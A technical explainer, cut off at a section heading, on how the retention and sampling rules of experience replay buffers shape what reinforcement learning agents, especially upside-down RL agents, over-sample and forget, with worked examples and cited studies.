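# How the contents of an experience replay buffer shape what a learned policy over-samples and forgets

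## Learning to act by supervised learning on stored episodes

An experience replay buffer stores the past experience from which a learning agent draws its training examples. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, agents usually fill the buffer themselves by repeatedly acting, recording what happened and training on the record. The buffer's contents therefore change as the agent improves, which in turn changes what the agent learns. For agents that learn only by supervised prediction, which here means learning to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded situation, the buffer is the whole training set.

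In LunarLander, an agent must set a simulated spacecraft down on a pad. It loses 100 points for a crash and earns 100 for a successful landing, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on this task with a buffer that kept only the 600 best-scoring episodes so far. The agent began with 50 episodes of random actions and added 20 per round of training, so the buffer overflowed in the 28th round and the worst flights began to drop out. The agent's average score rose past 200, which counts as solving the task. But by the later stages it was training mostly on flights close to the best possible, and it may have lost the ability to fly any other way. Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*,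 hypothesized this kind of forgetting, suggesting that when a buffer fills with high-return episodes, the agent trains on them too often and loses other behaviour.

### States, returns, policies and the first replay buffers

At each time step t the agent observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a number, the reward r_t. In LunarLander the state is a list of eight numbers (position, speed, angle and so on), and there are four actions: fire one of three engines, or none. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end. The return is the total reward collected over an episode, or over the rest of it from a given step:

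R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

An agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Lin (1992) introduced experience replay in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, a study of simulated agents that had to find food and avoid enemies. The basic algorithms of the time used each experience for a single adjustment of the network and then discarded it. Lin considered this wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to obtain. Lin's agents instead stored their experiences and presented them to the learning algorithm repeatedly. Later agents commonly draw at random from a large buffer, which also makes the examples in a training batch less correlated. Consecutive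 steps of one episode look much alike, and a random draw mixes them with steps from other episodes.

Lin also saw that replay can mislead an agent. Suppose an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and none the other 20%. An agent that has just escaped the penalty, and then trains on that one experience many times, will learn that the action is harmless. It has over-sampled the lucky outcome relative to how often that outcome occurs in the environment.

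### The training loop of upside-down reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning agents predict how much reward will follow from an action. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL), in which the desired reward is an input and the action is the output. The desired reward is part of a command, typically a pair (d, h) that means "obtain a return of d within h steps". A policy that chooses actions from both the state and a command is a command-conditioned policy. Ashley and colleagues describe the agent as a worker that carries out commands and a manager that issues them.

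The version that Srivastava and colleagues built runs as follows.

1. The agent takes random actions for a few dozen warm-up episodes and stores them in the buffer.
2. The training program picks a stored episode and a step within it. It adds up the rewards from that step to the end and counts the steps that remain. These two numbers become the command for that example, whatever the agent was aiming for at the time. This is hindsight labelling. An episode that began under a command for 200 points and ended with 40 is a perfectly good example of how to get 40.
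3. A neural network takes the state and the hindsight command as inputs and learns by ordinary supervised learning to give a high probability to the action that the agent actually took. On LunarLander each round has 150 such updates, with 768 examples in each.
4. The program looks at the best episodes in the buffer and derives new, ambitious commands from them.
5. The agent acts under those commands. After every step the program subtracts the reward just received from the desired return and takes one off the horizon. A command of (200, 300) followed by a reward of 5 becomes (195, 299).
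6. The new episodes go into the buffer, some old ones may leave it, and the loop returns to the second step.

Schmidhuber's original proposal trains on every pair of start and end points in an episode, so an episode of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples. Srivastava and colleagues used only the segments that run to the end of an episode, which leaves about one example per step. They chose these segments because the network then has fewer kinds of command to learn, and because they cared about the return to the end of the episode.

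The design of the network mattered a good deal. When Srivastava and colleagues joined the command and the state into one input, results varied widely between runs. Such a network can give the command almost no weight and still reduce its training error, especially early on, when the stored experience is less diverse. They switched to designs in which the command multiplies or gates the signals from the state, which makes the command harder to ignore.

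### The behaviour function as a ratio of counts

The object that the network approximates has a simple definition when states and actions are discrete. Srivastava and colleagues call it the behaviour function. For a set of stored episodes it is

B(a, s, d, h) = N_a(s, d, h) / N(s, d, h)

N(s, d, h) is the number of stored segments that start in state s, last h steps and have a total reward of d. N_a(s, d, h) is the number of those segments whose first action was a. So among the stored segments that achieved this command from state s, B is the share that began with a.

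Their toy environment has four states. From s0, action a1 leads to s1 with a reward of 2, and action a2 leads to s2 with a reward of 1. From s1, action a3 leads to s3 with a reward of −1. Episodes start in s0 or s1 and end in s2 or s3, so there are three possible episodes: a1 then a3, a2 alone, and a3 alone. If the buffer holds each episode once, the counts are as follows:

| State | Return d | Horizon h | Matching segments | First action | B |
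|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | a1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| s0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| s0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | a1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| s1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | a3 | 2/2 = 1 |

The second and third rows show why the command includes a horizon. An agent in s0 that must collect 1 point should take a2 if it has one step, and a1 if it has two, since 2 − 1 = 1.

Each command in this table has one right answer only because of the rewards chosen for the example. If the reward for a2 were 2 instead of 1, the command "2 points in one step" would fit both a1 and a2. With one copy of each episode in the buffer, B would give each action a probability of 1/2. With three copies of the episode that starts with a1 and one of the episode that starts with a2, the probabilities would be 3/4 and 1/4, even though the environment would be the same.

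Using the formula requires a search through the whole buffer for every query, and many queries have no match. For example, the ratio for "3 points in one step" from s0 is 0/0. In a task with continuous states, almost no query would have an exact match. A learned function is fast to evaluate and can generalise from similar cases. Srivastava and colleagues give the example that an agent that has hit a ball a few times should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit.

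The learned function need not be a neural network. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues, 2024) tests the same loop with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and with several other standard methods. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, random forests reached a reward of about 150 during training, compared with about 100 for a neural network. The network did better on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm.

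### How the buffer sets the next command

The supervised loss does not favour high returns. A network that has perfectly learned to crash on command has as low a loss as one that has perfectly learned to land. Srivastava and colleagues steer the policy towards high returns by keeping the best episodes in the buffer and setting the returns in new commands slightly above what those episodes achieved.

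To draw exploratory commands, the program selects a fixed number of episodes with the highest returns in the buffer. It sets the desired horizon to their average length, then draws the desired return uniformly between their mean return and one standard deviation above it. If the selected returns were 180, 190, 210 and 220, the mean would be 200 and the standard deviation about 16, so the desired return would fall between 200 and about 216 points.

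The number of selected episodes controls how high a return the agent is commanded to reach. The tuned LunarLander agent used the top 100 of its 600 stored episodes. For Swimmer, in which a three-link robot moves through a viscous fluid, the tuned agent stored 50 episodes and used only the best one. The standard deviation of a single return is zero, so that agent was always commanded to match its own record. Schmidhuber had suggested a much higher target, twice the highest reward so far.

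The procedure forms a loop in which the buffer determines the commands, the commands and the trained network determine the new episodes, and the new episodes change the buffer. For example, if the agent meets a command for 210 points, the new episode displaces a weaker one, M rises, and the next commands have a higher minimum return. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues, 2022) compares this to expectation maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two steps until the results settle. Here the steps are collecting data with the current policy and training on the most rewarding part of it. Srivastava and colleagues found that learning slows or stalls when the commands do not produce episodes meaningfully different from those already in the buffer.

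A buffer can fill with successful episodes even when no rule selects for them, because an agent succeeds more often as it improves. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) reports this for a different kind of agent, which learns a predictive model of its environment. As the agent's policy converged, successful episodes came to dominate the replay buffer, and the model was slow to learn from rare events.

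### Related supervised methods, and agents that learn values

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced goal-conditioned supervised learning, which uses the same loop with goal states in place of returns. If the agent was in one state and reached another h steps later, the action it took in the first state becomes an example of how to reach the second in h steps. The agent trains on every episode it has collected, without giving extra weight to the better ones.

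The Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applies the network architecture behind modern language models to this problem. It reads the most recent states, actions and desired remaining returns as one sequence and predicts the next action. It learns offline from a fixed dataset, so its behaviour doesn't affect its training data. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr et al., 2025) treats it as essentially a single round of UDRL.

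*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) first trains a model on a fixed dataset, then lets it act, labels the new episodes in hindsight and trains the model on them. It also rewards some randomness in the model's actions so that it keeps exploring.

Other agents learn a value function, which estimates the return from a state or from an action in that state. Q-learning, the best-known method, adjusts its estimate for an action towards the reward just received plus its own best estimate for the next state, a step known as a Bellman backup. Its targets therefore shift as the network learns, whereas the target in UDRL and related methods is the recorded action, which never changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the Decision Transformer as replacing a learned Bellman backup with sequence modelling.

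When a value-learning agent replays a stored crash, it lowers its value estimates for the actions that led to it, whereas a UDRL agent learns to take those actions when asked for the return the crash produced. Lin found that replaying actions the current policy would no longer choose can distort value estimates, and had the agents skip actions that had become improbable. For a supervised agent, an old episode remains a correct record of how to reach its outcome, although in random environments that outcome may owe more to luck than to the actions.

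### Four rules for what stays in the buffer

Two separate rules govern what the agent trains on. The retention rule decides which episodes stay in the buffer, and the sampling rule decides how often each stored episode comes up in training. Four retention rules cover most of the cases in the literature:

- A first-in-first-out buffer has a fixed capacity and discards its oldest content when something new arrives. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) uses one for a value-learning agent and samples from it uniformly. Zheng and colleagues fill theirs at the start with the highest-return episodes of the offline dataset, then replace the oldest episode each time the agent completes a new one.
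- An unbounded buffer never discards anything. Ashley and colleagues used one for CartPole, though their simpler experiment had a buffer of 100 episodes.
- Reservoir sampling keeps a bounded buffer that is always a uniform random sample of everything so far. Once a buffer of Z episodes is full, the nth episode to arrive enters with probability Z/n and replaces a stored episode chosen at random.
- A best-Z buffer keeps only the Z episodes with the highest returns so far. This is the rule that Srivastava and colleagues chose for UDRL, with Z between 50 and 600 depending on the task.

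Best-Z buffers are now used well beyond UDRL. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) stores up to 200 of the highest-reward answers for each prompt and rejects near-duplicates, so that variants of one good answer do not fill the buffer. In robotics, *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) keeps the 20 fastest successful runs so far, along with corrections from human operators. A second buffer holds all completed runs, good and bad, and each training batch draws half its examples from each buffer.

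## How a buffer's rules set the share of training each outcome receives

An outcome's share of the buffer at a given moment determines how often it will appear in the next training batch. Exposure is the expected number of times the training program draws a stored episode over the whole of training. The two can differ sharply, since an agent may have trained mostly on failures even though its buffer now holds only successes.

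A worked example shows how far apart they can get. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 episodes, and each one ends in either a high return or a low one. The chance of a high return rises linearly from 10% at the start to 90% at the end, so for episode i it is

p(i) = 0.1 + 0.8 × i/10,000

The example assumes this learning curve stays the same whatever the buffer does, but a real agent would learn faster or slower depending on its training data. The example also doesn't show whether changing an outcome's share of training changes the policy.

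### The share of high returns under each retention rule

The table gives the expected share of high returns at several points in the run. All the bounded buffers hold 100 episodes.

| After episode | Agent's chance of a high return | First-in-first-out | Unbounded or reservoir | Best-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 400 | 13% | 13% | 12% | 46% |
| 770 | 16% | 16% | 13% | 100% |
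| 5,000 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 100% |

The first-in-first-out buffer lags the agent by about 50 episodes, half its capacity, and still holds around ten failures at the end. A larger buffer lags further. With a capacity of 1,000, the final share would be 86%.

An unbounded buffer keeps every episode, so its share of high returns is an average over the whole history. After n episodes the expected share is 0.1 + 0.4 × n/10,000, which is only 50% when the agent's success rate reaches 90%. Reservoir sampling has the same expected share because it keeps a random sample of the same history. But with only 100 episodes in the sample, the actual share will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points.

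In the best-100 buffer, any high return displaces any low one, so the last low return leaves when the hundredth high return arrives. The expected number of high returns after n episodes is 0.1n + 0.00004n², which reaches 100 at about episode 770. The agent still fails in 84% of its episodes at that point, but its training data contain only successes. About 4,300 of the run's roughly 5,000 failures happen after that, and none of them enters the buffer. More capacity only delays this, and a best-1,000 buffer would lose its last failure after about 3,900 episodes.

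A real best-Z buffer ranks episodes by their exact returns, so once it has discarded all the failures, it keeps narrowing by discarding the successes with the lowest returns.

### Over-sampling relative to a reference

Whether a buffer over-samples an outcome depends on the share it is compared with. In the example, half of the final unbounded buffer is failures. The current policy fails 10% of the time, so the buffer over-samples failure by a factor of five relative to that policy. It does not over-sample failure relative to the agent's whole history, which is also half failures. The comparison with the commands the agent will receive in use depends on the user. Someone who only asks for high returns has no direct use for the failures, but the buffer matches the commands of someone who asks for high and low returns equally often.

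The best-100 buffer looks harmless or extreme depending on which of these standards is used. High returns make up 100% of the buffer, which is only slightly more than the 90% that the current policy achieves but twice their 50% share of the agent's history. Low returns no longer appear in the buffer, so a user who sometimes commands one is requesting an outcome outside the support of the training data (the set of outcomes that appear in it).

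The commands are the natural reference for Ashley and colleagues' forgetting hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns the ability to carry them out.

### Exposure over the whole of training

Let the training program make k draws each time a new episode arrives, choosing uniformly from the buffer. After n episodes an unbounded buffer holds n of them, so each draw has a 1/n chance of picking any particular one. Episode i is available from its own arrival until training ends at episode T. Its exposure is therefore

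k × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/T) ≈ k ln(T/i)

In the example, episode 100 gets about 4.6 × k draws and episode 9,000 gets about 0.1 × k. The average is k draws per episode, because the program makes kT draws over T episodes. But the first 1,000 episodes get 33% of the draws, and the last 1,000 get 0.5%.

A first-in-first-out buffer treats episodes almost equally. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) points out that discarding the oldest item fixes the time each item spends in the buffer. If the buffer holds Z episodes and training makes k draws per new episode, each episode stays for kZ draws and has a 1/Z chance of being picked on each, so it is drawn k times on average. The exceptions are at the start and end of the run. With Z = 100, episode 1 gets about 5.2 times as many draws because it has little competition while the buffer fills, and training stops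 before the last 100 episodes have spent their full time in the buffer.

If k is constant, an outcome's share of all draws equals its average share of the buffer over training. The high-return share of the unbounded buffer rises linearly from 10% to 50%, so it averages 30%. The exposure formula gives the same result, since weighting each episode's chance of success by ln(T/i) and averaging over the run gives 0.1 + 0.8/4 = 0.3.

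| Retention rule | High returns in the final buffer | High returns among all draws |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out, 100 episodes | 90% | 50% |
| Unbounded | 50% | 30% |
| Reservoir, 100 episodes | 50% | 30% |
| Best-100 | 100% | 96% |

High returns make up 50% of the agent's history but only 30% of its training on the unbounded buffer. The buffer therefore over-samples failures relative to that history, especially early ones, even though the program never discards an episode and always draws uniformly.

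How often a best-Z buffer replays an episode depends on how long the episode stays among the best Z. An episode that enters a best-100 buffer at episode 2,000 and never drops out is drawn 80 times as often by the end of training as it would be in a first-in-first-out buffer, and 50 times as often as in an unbounded one. Srivastava and colleagues' LunarLander agent makes 115,200 draws per round from a buffer of 600 episodes, an average of 192 per episode. At that rate, an episode that stayed in the buffer for 50 rounds would supply 9,600 training examples.

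Reservoir sampling gives each episode the same expected number of draws as an unbounded buffer, but it distributes those draws very unevenly. Episode 5,000 has a 2% chance of entering the buffer. If it enters, it is drawn about 35,000 times on average, and otherwise it is never drawn.

Actual counts also vary around the expected ones. With k = 10, episode 9,000 of the unbounded buffer is drawn about once on average and has a 35% chance of never being drawn. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) reports simulations of this variation in a buffer of 20 steps with four draws per new step, where each step should be drawn about four times once the buffer is full. Random sampling drew some steps more than 10 times and others not at all. Going through the buffer in shuffled order, as supervised training usually does with a dataset, reduced the maximum to six.

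### The same logarithm in value-learning agents

Several groups have derived the exposure formula for value-learning agents, which usually store and draw single steps of an episode, called transitions. *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) considers a buffer of 1,000 transitions with one draw per new transition. If the buffer starts empty, transition t is drawn 1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/1000 times on average over the first 1,000 updates. If it starts full of older data, the average is (1000 − t)/1000. The paper describes both cases as favouring older data, but the imbalance in the full buffer arises because the count stops while the newer transitions are still in the buffer and can still be drawn.

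Han, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Regularly Updated Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithm*, calculate how often transitions are drawn in a typical run of a million steps, with batches of 128 and a buffer large enough to keep everything. On average, each of the earliest transitions is drawn about 1,147 times and the last one 0.000128 times. Han and colleagues propose collecting a block of experience before each block of training, so that new transitions enter together and make up more of the buffer when training resumes. Making the entire run one block would equalise exposure, but the agent would then collect all its data with an untrained policy.

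The imbalance may contribute to primacy bias, a tendency of agents to overfit their earliest experience. A common remedy is to reset part of the network periodically. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, point out that resets don't change the sampling, so the restarted network trains on the same imbalanced data. In their test on a simulated walking humanoid, an agent with resets still developed large value errors on its newest data.

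Their sampling rule lowers a transition's weight by a small fraction at each step. They prove that under pure exponential decay no transition's exposure exceeds a fixed constant, however long training lasts. Pure decay would also make old data practically disappear, which they found can hurt performance, so they set a minimum weight. The oldest transitions are therefore still sampled, though less often than under uniform sampling.

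Wang and colleagues' method, emphasising recent experience, also favours new data. In a phase of 1,000 updates, the first batch comes from nearly the whole buffer, and each later batch comes from a slightly smaller window of recent transitions. If the window shrinks by 0.4% each time, the last batch comes from the newest 2%. According to *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective* (2021), this method gives all transitions almost the same expected number of draws.

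### Drawing by episode or by step

The worked example counts draws by episode, but a program that draws uniformly from all stored steps picks each episode in proportion to its length. Suppose that high-return episodes last 400 steps and low-return ones 100, as they might in a balancing task where a fall ends the episode. Successes are then half of the final unbounded buffer by episode but 80% of it by step. Over the whole run they take about 61% of the draws, compared with 30% when draws are by episode. If success instead means finishing quickly, and the lengths are swapped, successes make up only 20% of the stored steps at the end.

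To choose a training example, the Online Decision Transformer first picks an episode with probability proportional to its number of steps, then picks a stretch of 20 steps within it. Zheng and colleagues adopted this procedure so that all such stretches would be about equally likely. They also observed that when every step brings a reward of zero or more, as in several standard locomotion tasks, longer episodes tend to have higher returns, so the rule resembles weighting episodes by return.

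The retention rule also favours high returns, at least at first, because the buffer starts full of the best offline episodes (1,000 of them for the locomotion tasks). The program makes 300 updates of 256 examples each for every new episode, so k is 76,800.

How quickly this buffer changes depends on episode length. The main results come after 200,000 steps of online experience. If every episode ran to its limit of 1,000 steps, that would be 200 episodes, enough to replace only a fifth of the buffer, and most of the final training data would still be the best offline episodes. An agent that fell over early would complete more episodes in the same number of steps and so replace more of the buffer. Zheng and colleagues also tried starting with randomly chosen offline episodes, which did slightly worse than starting with the best ones.

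If the UDRL loop samples episodes uniformly, long and short episodes get equal weight, so a step in a short episode is sampled more often than a step in a long one.

Hindsight labelling sets the command for each example to the return from the chosen step onwards, so a 250-point run by a walking robot can supply an example of how to collect 20 points in its final steps. A best-Z buffer therefore still contains some commands for small returns, but it pairs them only with states that occur late in good episodes.

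### Sampling by prediction error

Prioritised experience replay favours the transitions that the value network predicts worst. It measures surprise by the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the network's current estimate for an action and the Q-learning target. Liu and Zou (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual rule for the probability of drawing transition i:

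P(i) = |δ_i|^β / Σ_j |δ_j|^β

Setting β to zero gives uniform sampling, and larger values concentrate the draws on the worst predictions.

Such a rule can make an outcome's share of the draws differ from its share of the buffer. The example's final first-in-first-out buffer holds 90 high-return episodes and 10 low-return ones. If the errors on the low-return episodes are four times as large and β = 1, those ten episodes take 40/130, or 31%, of the draws. Their share shrinks as the network learns to predict them. Exposure therefore depends on the course of training, so no formula like k ln(T/i) can give it in advance. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists prioritised sampling among the ways in which earlier training affects later training.

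Liu and Zou analysed prioritised replay in a toy problem where the agent learns only two numbers. It slowed learning when the buffer and the batches were small, because concentrating on the largest errors made the estimates overshoot. With larger buffers, it could speed up learning. Wang and colleagues found that prioritised replay sometimes helped on simulated robots, but less than emphasising recent experience did.

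All of this concerns agents with a value function. A UDRL agent has no temporal-difference error, and the closest equivalent would be its loss in predicting the recorded action. High loss on an example might mean that the network has forgotten how to produce that outcome, or that the recorded action was random and no amount of training would make it predictable.

### Buffer capacity and the age of the data

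For several years, most deep reinforcement learning researchers copied a buffer capacity of one million transitions. In *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, Zhang and Sutton (2017) varied the capacity for Q-learning agents on three tasks and found that it affected performance considerably. On LunarLander, a small neural network did best with a buffer of 1,000 transitions and failed to solve the task with 100,000 or more.

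Zhang and Sutton argue that a large buffer can hurt learning because it delays the effect of new experience. In a full buffer of m transitions, with one draw per step, the chance that a new transition is drawn within n steps of its arrival is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^n. For n = 1,000, this is 63% in a buffer of 1,000 but 0.1% in a buffer of a million. To counter this, they added the latest transition to every batch, which guarantees that each transition is used at least once. This made large buffers much less harmful in a grid world and on LunarLander, but did little on Pong.

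Enlarging a first-in-first-out buffer makes it hold more data and makes its oldest data older. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, separated these two effects by also varying the replay ratio, the number of training updates per step of new experience. With the usual settings of a million transitions and a replay ratio of 0.25, the oldest transition came from a policy 250,000 updates old.

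On 14 Atari games, the Rainbow agent performed better when its buffer held more transitions with the same maximum age. It also generally performed better when the buffer stayed the same size but held younger data. The clearest exceptions were Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very rare. With a buffer of 10 million transitions, limiting the data to recent policies hurt performance on both games, apparently because those policies seldom found the reward.

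How much a larger buffer helped also depended on the learning algorithm. Enlarging the buffer from one million to 10 million transitions at the same replay ratio improved Rainbow by 28.7% and the simpler DQN agent by 0.1%. Since the gains differed this much between two Q-learning agents playing the same games, there is little reason to expect either figure to carry over to a supervised agent.

### Recency, replay volume and sampling entropy

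Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that exposure is a poor guide to performance because it combines several things. Two agents can give a transition the same number of draws, one because its sampler favours new data and the other because it trains more. They describe replay at each step by these quantities instead:

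- Expected recency is the average position of the sampled transitions in the buffer, on a scale from 0 for the oldest to 1 for the newest. Uniform sampling has an expected recency of 0.5.
- Replay volume is the number of updates per step of new experience times the batch size. It is the k of the exposure formula, counted in steps.
- Sampling entropy measures how widely the sampler spreads its draws. A sampler can favour new data by ignoring everything outside a recent window, which gives low entropy, or by tilting the probabilities gently across the whole buffer.

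Their own sampler gradually favors newer transitions. In a full buffer, the probability of drawing a transition doubles with every tenth of the way from oldest to newest, so the newest is about 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest. The expected recency is about 0.86, on a scale from 0 for the oldest transition to 1 for the newest. The sampler has the highest entropy of any distribution with that expected recency.

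Researchers tested the effect of replay volume by training an agent called SimbaV2 on 13 humanoid robot tasks from the HumanoidBench suite, for a million steps each. One sweep reduced the number of updates per step from 2 to 1/16, and another reduced the batch size from 256 to 16. At the high end of both sweeps, uniform sampling did about as well as sampling that favoured recent data. As the volume fell, favouring recent data gave a growing advantage.

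The buffer in these runs held a million transitions, so it never had to discard any. Uniform sampling therefore favoured early data as much as it did with the unbounded buffer in the worked example, but this hardly mattered at high volume, probably because late transitions were still drawn many times. By the formula, a transition that arrives nine-tenths of the way through the run is drawn about 0.1k times. With 2 updates per step and batches of 256, k is 512 and the transition is drawn about 54 times, which may well be enough to learn from it. With 1/16 of an update per step, k is 16 and it is drawn fewer than twice.

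One comparison of sampling entropy used samplers with the same expected recency, about 0.85, to train BRC, an agent that learns many HumanoidBench tasks at once. The sampler with a gentle tilt toward recent transitions did best. Uniform sampling from a first-in-first-out buffer of about 300,000 transitions came second, ahead of uniform sampling from the full million. The "emphasising recent experience" sampler, which had the lowest entropy, did worst.

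To reach a recency of 0.85 in that last comparison, the method had to draw many of its batches from a very small window. When Korniak and colleagues tuned the method separately for the same agent, it finished only slightly behind the gentle tilt. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that an extreme setting is harmful than that the method itself is.

Korniak and colleagues also tested FastTD3, which collects experience from many simulated robots in parallel. Across 29 tasks, the gentle tilt learned up to 1.35 times as fast as uniform sampling, while prioritised replay did about as well as uniform sampling. They present this as a case of low replay volume, but their own definition doesn't quite support that. FastTD3 makes 1/64 of an update per step with batches of 32,768, so its replay volume is 512, the same as SimbaV2's at its standard settings. The sweeps, which change the volume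 within one agent, are better evidence for their claim than comparisons between agents.

Preliminary experiments also tested retention rules that discarded transitions based on their estimated value, their advantage over other actions or their novelty. None worked better than discarding the oldest transitions.

These agents all learn a value function and use it to train the policy. A UDRL agent may gain less from favoring recent experience, since its old examples stay correct.

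Replay volume could still matter for the supervised agent of Srivastava and colleagues. If a LunarLander episode lasts 300 steps, that agent makes about 19 draws per new step. This is close to the low end of the SimbaV2 sweep, where the choice of sampler made the most difference. Korniak and colleagues did not test a supervised agent, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for one.

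## When the mix of returns changes what a policy learns

A large change in how often an outcome appears in training can leave the policy unchanged. Suppose a learner has unlimited data and can represent any function. For every state s and return R, it learns P(a | s, R), the share of each action a among the stored examples with that state and return. This is Srivastava and colleagues' behaviour function, with the horizon included in the state to shorten the formulas.

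### Why the weights cancel

Suppose the retention and sampling rules together multiply the frequency of each example by a weight w(s, R). The weight may depend on the state and the return, but not on the action. The ideal learner then arrives at

P_w(a | s, R) = w(s, R) P(s, R, a) / Σ_b w(s, R) P(s, R, b) = P(a | s, R)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Every term contains the same weight, so it cancels. The only requirement is that the weight is greater than zero.

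Suppose a buffer holds 80 examples from one state with a return of 10, of which 60 start with action a1 and 20 with a2. It also holds 40 examples from that state with a return of 2, of which 10 start with a1 and 30 with a2. If training draws each high-return example five times as often, the effective counts for those examples become 300 and 100. A command for a return of 10 still gives a1 a probability of 75%, and a command for a return of 2 still gives it 25%. The weighting would affect a learner that imitated the buffer without using the command, raising its probability of choosing a1 from 58% to 70%.

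Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. The inputs (here the state and the command) change in frequency, while the relation between input and output stays the same. If a model can represent the true relation, weighting the examples may have no effect, and with enough data the ordinary unweighted fit is already the best. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace this point to a 2000 result by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

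### Selection by the return of a whole episode

Retention rules such as best-Z rank episodes by their total return G, but the command at step t refers only to the remaining return, R_t. The two differ by the reward collected so far, C_t, so a rule based on G gives each example a weight of w(C_t + R_t). At the first state C_t is zero, so examples with the same return have the same weight and it cancels. Later in the episode, two examples with the same state and remaining return can have different weights because their C_t can differ.

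Suppose two episodes pass through the same state, each with 50 points still to come. The first has collected 100 points so far and continues with action a1, while the second has collected 300 and continues with a2. An agent trained on both episodes learns to choose each action half the time in that state, but if the buffer keeps only episodes that total more than 200 points, the agent learns to always choose a2.

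The weight cancels again if the state records the reward so far, because C_t is then the same for every example with a given state. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues extend the state in this way to include returns in their analysis of UDRL. The weight also cancels if all the data came from a single policy that looks only at the current state, since the reward so far then gives no further information about the next action. UDRL doesn't meet this condition, because the agent's desired return shrinks with every reward it receives, which makes its actions depend on past rewards, and because its buffer holds data from policies at many stages of training.

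The shift from a1 to a2 may be harmless. In a deterministic environment, both actions lead to 50 points, and the rest of each episode supplies examples of how to finish. Ashley and colleagues drew a similar distinction from their experiments, where the distribution of training samples seemed to drastically affect which policy the agent learned without otherwise making that policy invalid.

### Outcomes that disappear from the data

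If the weight on a return falls to zero, the formula becomes 0/0. An ideal learner would treat a share of 0.01% the same as a share of 50%, but at 0% it has nothing to learn from. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues at first leave the policy undefined there, and later give every action the same probability for convenience. A neural network will still output some policy, based on what it learned from other returns and from earlier training.

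In the earlier worked example, the best-100 buffer loses its last failure at about episode 770. An ideal learner would be affected only by the removal of that last failure, not by the long decline in failures before it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged this drawback when they chose a best-Z buffer, warning that by the end of training the agent may not reliably obey commands for low returns because it sees such returns only at the beginning.

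An outcome can also be missing from one state but common in others. For instance, a buffer of successful landings gives the agent no direct evidence of how to get a small return when it is high above the ground.

### Commands that cover a range of returns

The cancellation argument assumes that each command names one exact return. Schmidhuber also proposed commands of the form "get more than d", which many different returns satisfy. For such a command, the ideal learner averages over all the qualifying returns in proportion to their shares of the data:

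P(a | s, R > d) = Σ_(R>d) P(R | s) P(a | s, R) / Σ_(R>d) P(R | s)

More generally, for any set D of acceptable returns and any weight w(s, R),

P_w(a | s, R ∈ D) = Σ_(R∈D) w(s, R) P(R | s) P(a | s, R) / Σ_(R∈D) w(s, R) P(R | s)

The weight now stays inside the sums, and it cancels only if it is the same for every return in D.

Suppose one action from some state leads to a rough landing worth 100 points, another leads to a clean landing worth 250, and all the others lead to a crash with a negative return. The command is "more than 0". Early in training, 30% of the examples from this state are rough landings and 10% are clean ones, so the policy chooses the rough landing 75% of the time and averages about 138 points. Later, the shares are 10% and 70%, so the policy chooses the clean landing 87.5% of the time and averages about 231 points. Its return is always above 0 in both cases, but the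 buffer determines how far above 0 the average is.

Ashley and colleagues create examples of these commands by pairing stored episodes at random. One episode's return is the threshold, and comparing it with the other episode's return decides whether the example means "more than", "less than" or "exactly". The mix of returns above a threshold affects an ideal learner, but how often the threshold comes up does not. Ashley and colleagues suspect that a growing surplus of large returns led their agent to favour the highest reward a command allowed in a six-armed bandit task.

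A command can match several outcomes even if it doesn't specify a range. For example, if commands in the four-state toy environment left out the horizon, both a1 and a2 would fit "1 point" from s0, and which one the policy favored would depend on the mix of episodes in the buffer. Something similar can happen when a network responds almost identically to commands for 200 and 205 points, because the mix of returns in that range then affects its response to both.

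### Actions chosen under other commands

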